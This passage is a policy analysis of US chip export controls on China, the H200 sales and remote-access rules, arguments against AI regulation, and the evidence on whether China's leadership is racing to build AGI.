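BIS said that it was acting "to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI, but did not explain how selling chips to China would do that. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had explained sales of a weaker chip, the H20, by telling CNBC that the administration wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The idea is that if they keep using Nvidia's chips and software, Huawei will get less business and have less money to improve its own.

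Lutnick's argument is reasonable if the United States and China are competing for markets, but much weaker if they are racing to AGI, because compute is what Chinese laboratories most need. A company that bought 30,000 H200s could use them to train a model above the Biden administration's threshold in about three months. Someone who believed the race claim could still favor the sales if AGI were far enough away for Huawei's lost revenue to matter more than China's extra compute, but could hardly also say that the next few years will decide everything.

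The H200 policy also brings back the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected. BIS said the conditions were partly meant to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding American capabilities or supply, a much less demanding goal than the largest possible lead. The decision is some evidence that the administration was not acting on the race claim, but it isn't conclusive, because Trump may also have wanted to raise revenue, improve trade relations with Beijing or please Nvidia.

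Ten months later the administration reversed direction and tightened controls on remote access to AI chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent time on advanced American chips in foreign data centers instead of importing them. McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a data center company with an office in Singapore, was suspected of selling this kind of access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from using foreign data centers to get around the limits on physical shipments. "Super Intelligence Technology" in the title refers to ordinary AI chips and servers, because agencies were by then using Trump's new name for AI.

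The rule took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster explains that exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center providing "significant" compute to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined performance score above 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s. That is roughly a fortieth of the 30,000 in the earlier example, so the rule covers far more than the training of frontier models. Data centers that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a license. BIS also began requiring licenses for most shipments of these chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because buyers there might pass them on to China.

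Letting a Chinese company apply to buy H200s for use in Shanghai is consistent with making it harder for the same company to rent them in Malaysia if the aim is to keep China behind and dependent on American suppliers. The January policy already kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations abroad. A licensed sale also gives BIS a known buyer, a tested chip and a limit on quantity, and a rental might give it none of these. A foreign data center could also rent out chips newer than the H200, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China. The two rules would fit poorly with a response to a sprint for AGI, because the government would be allowing Nvidia to supply a competitor in that race.

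### The race as a reason not to regulate

Talk of a race has also influenced how Washington treats its own companies. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that without it the United States would lose to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, but the White House used a version of the supporters' argument in the Action Plan three weeks later.

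In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University who is also affiliated with a center at Yale, argues that this belief depends on three false promises: that the lead will last, that deregulation speeds up innovation, and that the result is better security. He thinks the belief survives because companies like freedom from oversight and politicians like simple stories.

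Abiri argues against a lasting lead by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. A gap in test scores is hard to convert into months, but the figures suggest that a lead in software can disappear quickly. This seriously weakens the case for giving up permanent safeguards to gain a temporary advantage. It matters less if AGI is a threshold, as Kuiken thinks, because arriving a few months early might then be enough. Abiri responds that countries racing to AGI would end up deploying systems they could not control.

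Abiri is less convincing on innovation. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and he gives environmental standards for cars as a success. He notes that much of the research on this question concerns environmental regulation. But carmakers plan models years in advance, while an AI company could lose most of its lead in a three-month delay. Some AI rules would slow companies down, and supporters of those rules have to argue that the delay is worth it.

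Supporters of a large lead can reasonably reply that it allows time for safety work. The Bureau of Industry and Security made a version of this argument in January 2025, saying that releasing advanced AI in stages would give people time to understand the risks of each generation and develop "safety mitigations" before the most advanced weights and the largest clusters spread around the world. If American companies are 12 months ahead, they can spend three months testing a dangerous model and still be nine months ahead, but with a two-month lead the same tests would put them behind.

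A lead over China helps safety only if somebody decides to use the time for it. In the Action Plan, the White House proposed that the government evaluate frontier models for cyber and weapons risks and fund research on controlling AI, but it did not propose making companies delay a release if the results were bad. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that trying to reach AGI first could produce a race to the bottom on safety. They want the United States to work on safety both alone and with other countries. The case for chip controls is compatible with this, since Washington could restrict chips to lengthen its lead and use part of that lead for mandatory testing.

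The argument against regulation therefore depends on China's intentions far more than the argument for chip controls does. Light regulation may be good for growth whatever China intends, but that is an ordinary trade-off between growth and safety, in which a country can accept some delay. A three-month delay becomes a national danger only if China is close behind and its leaders intend to use those months to reach AGI first.

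## Does the evidence show that the Party is racing to AGI?

Officials who say China is racing to AGI rarely state what they assume about its leaders. For the claim to be true, those leaders must at least think AGI is near, want to reach it first, and be able to steer companies and compute toward it. Officials who want the United States to race in response usually also assume that the Party would use AGI to dominate other countries and wouldn't slow down for fear of losing control.

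These assumptions rest on what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. Its supporters think that a small lead in AI could become permanent, as in Kuiken's race to a threshold, and that the leader could then build weapons that overcome any rival's defenses. Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to race, so it matters a great deal whether China's leaders believe it.

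### Xi's remarks and the "AI+" policy

In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the small group at the top of the Party. He called for advances in basic theory as well as wider use of AI, and told members to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, translates this remark and interprets the session as a tacit endorsement of AGI.

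Xi was plainly describing a competition, but Chan (2026) points out in *Does China care about AGI?* that he did not mention AGI. In *China's AI Strategy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) reports that the headline on state television was about keeping "an application-oriented approach". The passages Rinehart quotes are about factories, data, schools and government purchasing. Xi's remarks are good evidence for the leadership claim, but Johnson can connect them to AGI only by arguing that the Party's phrase "new-generation AI" has included AGI since 2017.

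The State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025 is even harder to read as a plan for AGI. It covers the use of AI in science, industry, consumption and government, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson thinks it made AGI a goal of national planning, but the passages he quotes concern scientific models, AI agents and "AI-native" companies. Chan found no direct reference to AGI in the policy and compares it to "Internet+", a 2015 campaign to spread the internet through the economy. Johnson replies, in effect, that adoption and frontier research support each other. They do, but a government that only wanted adoption would have written much the same policy.

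The Politburo did use the usual Chinese term for AGI in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. In a debate ChinaTalk staged in early 2025, an imaginary Believer and an imaginary Skeptic disagree about what the Politburo meant. The Skeptic notes that the Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, soon explained the term as AI that can do many kinds of task, and added that it was at an early stage. But the explanation, which Chan quotes, only partly supports the Skeptic. The newspaper equated the term with "strong AI" and described a system that generalizes "in a human-like way" and solves new problems creatively. That is less than matching people at nearly everything, but more than a chatbot that can also write code. The leaders may have been endorsing something like AGI without expecting it soon.

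There is little sign that Party leaders expected AGI soon. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue that most of China's influential policy advisers consider today's methods a promising step toward AGI but probably not enough to reach it. But Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once briefed Xi, wrote in February 2025 that AI was in a "transitional phase" from weak to strong, though he could have meant one lasting 20 years. AI has improved enormously since then, and leaders who were doubtful in 2025 may have changed their minds.

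### Half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan

The most authoritative text is the 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026 and guides policy until 2030. In a section on algorithms, the government promises to encourage innovation in agents, robots and other kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in the English translation by EUCLERA, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. The Chinese sentence, quoted in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has no word for "actively".

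Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The same Chinese term appears once in the 2017 AI plan, but a five-year plan carries more weight. One participant in the online discussion said that provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on the five-year plan's priorities, so even half a sentence in it may attract money.

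The phrase also gives some support to Johnson's argument that AGI was moving from local experiments into national policy. Beijing's city government promised in 2023 to explore "new paths toward AGI", and the national planners used almost the same words three years later. Chan answers that the city's measures consisted of ordinary support for computing, data and models, which suggests that officials sometimes use the term as little more than a fashionable name for AI.

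The planners' omissions are more revealing. The sentence does not define general AI, set a date or budget, or name a responsible ministry. The government makes a firmer promise elsewhere, to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", but it comes at the end of an entry on brain science that is mostly about studying the brain and treating its diseases. The separate entry on AI covers chips, software, algorithms and data but does not mention general AI, while "AI+" has its own chapter.

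Specialists writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) disagreed about the plan's tone more than its content. Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan, and noted military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions". Johanna Costigan pointed out that the government's 2026 work report, which sets out the year's priorities, did not mention AGI. She concluded that AGI had made it into the five-year plan but was not "pressing enough" for the one-year plan.

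This is evidence for a weak form of the AGI-goal claim, that the state wants researchers to look for a route to general AI. It is poor evidence for the race claim, because a government rushing along a route it had already chosen would probably not tell people to explore.

### What Chinese scientists are working on

The most detailed case that China is serious about AGI comes from William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They collected 850 papers that scientists in China published between 2018 and 2022 on what Hannas and Chang considered precursors to AGI. They searched in Chinese and English for a dozen subjects, including reasoning, memory, robotics, perception and brain-inspired hardware, then chose the relevant papers by hand with the help of experts. The papers had more than 2,000 authors, and 61 of the papers discussed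 AGI without addressing any of these subjects. Hannas and Chang concluded that China's claims to be working toward AGI were genuine.

The collection shows that the research exists, but not how much priority it had. Its compilers discarded thousands of papers on subjects such as driverless cars and drones, and they say that the remaining ones do not represent Chinese AI research as a whole. They also did not compare China with other countries. A search for papers on computer vision, reasoning and robot navigation would find plenty in the United States or Germany, but the German papers would not prove that the German government was trying to build AGI.

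CSET probably overstates how concentrated the work was when it attributes 587 papers, about 70 percent of the total, to five institutions in Beijing. That number is the sum of the five institutions' separate counts, so papers with authors at two of them seem to be counted twice.

The institutions are better evidence than the papers. In 2020 Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose founder, Song-Chun Zhu, had been a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2022 the institute became the host of a national key laboratory of general AI. So the state pays for research that its scientists describe as AGI research. This supports the claim that AGI is a goal, but it doesn't show that the state is racing to get there, because governments fund many ambitious laboratories without racing.

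Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) go further in *Wuhan's AI Development*, calling AGI China's "national goal" and saying that China and the US are racing to build it. Their main evidence is two projects in Wuhan, an industrial city in central China. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei are supplying AI to local industry, while a group that includes Zhu is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of simulated people. Officials could use the simulator to test policies and monitor people's movements. The developers hope that an AI with the Party's values built in will develop into AGI by learning from a real city.

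If this works, counting chips would be a bad way to measure China's progress. But the projects are modest for a crash program. In September 2024, Wuhan's main AI computing center had a capacity of 400 petaflops, on paper roughly equal to 400 Nvidia H200 chips, and was serving about 300 companies. The phrase that Hannas and colleagues translate as "autonomously controllable AGI" is also less dramatic than it sounds, because Chinese officials use the adjective for technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. Johnson and others translate it as "autonomous and controllable" or "self-reliant".

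### Ambitious companies and scattered chips

Several Chinese companies want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI", and Moonshot's founder named his company after that ambition. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, wants to go beyond AGI to superintelligence, and he defined both terms much as American companies do. Wu was speaking for Alibaba, though Johnson quotes his statement as a sign that the Party-state considers AGI attainable. Baidu's Robin Li, by contrast, has said that the best systems are far from AGI.

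The Party could probably push these companies harder. It has restrained them before, most famously when regulators cracked down on Jack Ma's Alibaba, but it usually steers them more gently. Charles Sun, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, describes subsidies and government contracts that make it profitable to use Chinese chips, and says that the state is not telling companies which models to build. In the new plan, the government also promises leading companies more freedom to choose technical approaches.

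The state's use of compute is more informative, because Chinese developers never have enough of it. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15 percent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). A government racing to AGI would concentrate its small share in a few places. ChinaTalk's Skeptic says that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small and often underused sites. When the industry ministry listed AGI alongside the metaverse in a call for projects, it asked under the AGI heading for data centers with just 1,024 chips.

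US export controls, which the Believer blames for the lack of giant clusters, explain why China has fewer chips but not why it spreads them so thinly. The new plan includes feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which could be the start of a change, though the same section also contains a promise of cheaper computing for small businesses.

Chan looks for other signs of a secret push toward AGI. Beijing has been cautious about importing H200 chips, because it also wants to protect Chinese chipmakers, and as of February 2026 it had not taken over Alibaba's or Tencent's data centers. Both facts are hard to reconcile with a rush to AGI. He adds that the government still promotes open models, whereas a country racing to AGI would keep its best work secret. This is weaker evidence, since a country that is behind has fewer secrets to lose by publishing and may gain users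 abroad.

Chan testified to the House committee in April that Chinese policymakers and most of the industry were running several races, including one to make models more efficient. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this to both the industry's constraints and the government's priorities. It would be useful to know which matters more, because if companies chose efficiency because they couldn't get chips, they might start racing more like American companies as soon as they could.

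### What the distillation accusation implies

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). A company distills a model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than discovering everything for itself. *Sharper* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes unauthorized distillation as a way for Chinese developers to get around their shortage of compute.

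If the accusation is true, some Chinese companies are following the leaders closely. Distillation can narrow the gap quickly, but only after someone else has built a better model. To overtake the leaders, a company would need its own research and compute. It might use distillation to catch up before trying to overtake them, so the accusation doesn't rule out a race, but it isn't evidence of one.

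The accusation of distillation is also directed at companies. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. This shows that they tolerate it, but not that they ordered it. The sensible American response is to make distillation harder, because building stronger models faster without protecting them would mostly give Chinese companies better models to distill.

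### What the Party would do with AGI

Americans who fear a Chinese victory usually have the Party's record in mind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that AI will soon be powerful enough for repression on an unprecedented scale and might even change the balance of power among nations. Anthropic gains when its Chinese competitors fall behind, but the worry about repression is reasonable, and Wuhan's social simulator is a good example of how the Party might use AI for control at home. There is much less public evidence that the Party plans to dominate other countries with AGI.

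Chinese technologists also talk less about a winner-take-all race. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, has argued that Chinese teams can quickly copy a method once someone else has shown it works, as they did with electric cars. If Party leaders agree with him, they have little reason to pay the enormous cost of being first. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes examines how either Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI emerges. This approach makes more sense than treating AGI as a prize for the winner, because a country could build AGI first and still use it badly or lose control of it.

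This evidence doesn't mean that the United States can rely on Chinese restraint. A government with no plan to dominate others might be tempted to do so once it could. Chinese AI systems may also be dangerous without a race. Daniel Remler, also of CNAS, wants officials to measure the absolute risks of Chinese AI instead of asking only who is ahead.

### Fear of losing control

The Party has a strong interest in not building something it can't control, and its public commitments are consistent with that. In the new plan, the government promises to manage AI risks over a system's whole life, with security assessments, early warnings and emergency response. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan on AI governance that called for "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness". These promises are ambiguous, because the same Chinese word means both safety and security, and officials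 may be thinking more of political dissent than of an AI that escapes its operators.

But the state has shown that it will accept delay. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for regulators to finish their rules and approve its public release. If the Party would hold back a chatbot over what it might say about politics, it might also hold back a system that its censors could not control. Leaders might instead see AGI as the best tool for staying in power, or fear an American AGI more than their own.

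American policy documents have hardly considered whether the Party's political caution about chatbots would also slow its work on AGI. The Commission described China's political tests for chatbots in 2024 but did not address this question, and neither did Biden in his 2024 memorandum or Trump in his AI Action Plan. This is a serious omission in the case for racing, because China is less of a threat if it might stop on its own.

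### Could the United States start the race it fears?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using China as the excuse. They argue in The Wire China that companies cite the Chinese threat to resist regulation, and that the idea of a single winner makes cooperation harder. Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and warn the United States not to provoke it.

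If the US government announced a crash program, Chinese leaders who had doubted that AGI was near might decide that the Americans knew something they didn't, and move the country's chips into a few laboratories. American officials could then point to those laboratories as proof that they had been right. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side could easily overestimate the other.

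The Commission's call for an AGI program probably had little to do with the wording of the Five-Year Plan. The plan came 16 months later, but Beijing's city government was already using nearly the same phrase in 2023. The danger is plausible, but there isn't good evidence that it has happened yet.

Defenders of the official view reply that a government in a real race would hide it, so public texts are weak evidence. They are partly right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts out 20 percent sure that China is racing. If a racing government would keep quiet 60 percent of the time and a non-racing one 90 percent of the time, official silence lowers the estimate only to about 14 percent. Scattered compute should be much stronger evidence against a race. If a racing government would scatter its chips 10 percent of the time and a non-racing one 80 percent of the time, that evidence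 alone lowers the estimate from 20 percent to about 3 percent.

Even 3 percent could justify precautions if the harm were great enough, as Kuiken's argument implies. The estimate could also go out of date quickly. DeepSeek showed how fast a Chinese laboratory can catch up, and a government that already has the chips, researchers and authority could reorganize them much faster than build them from nothing.
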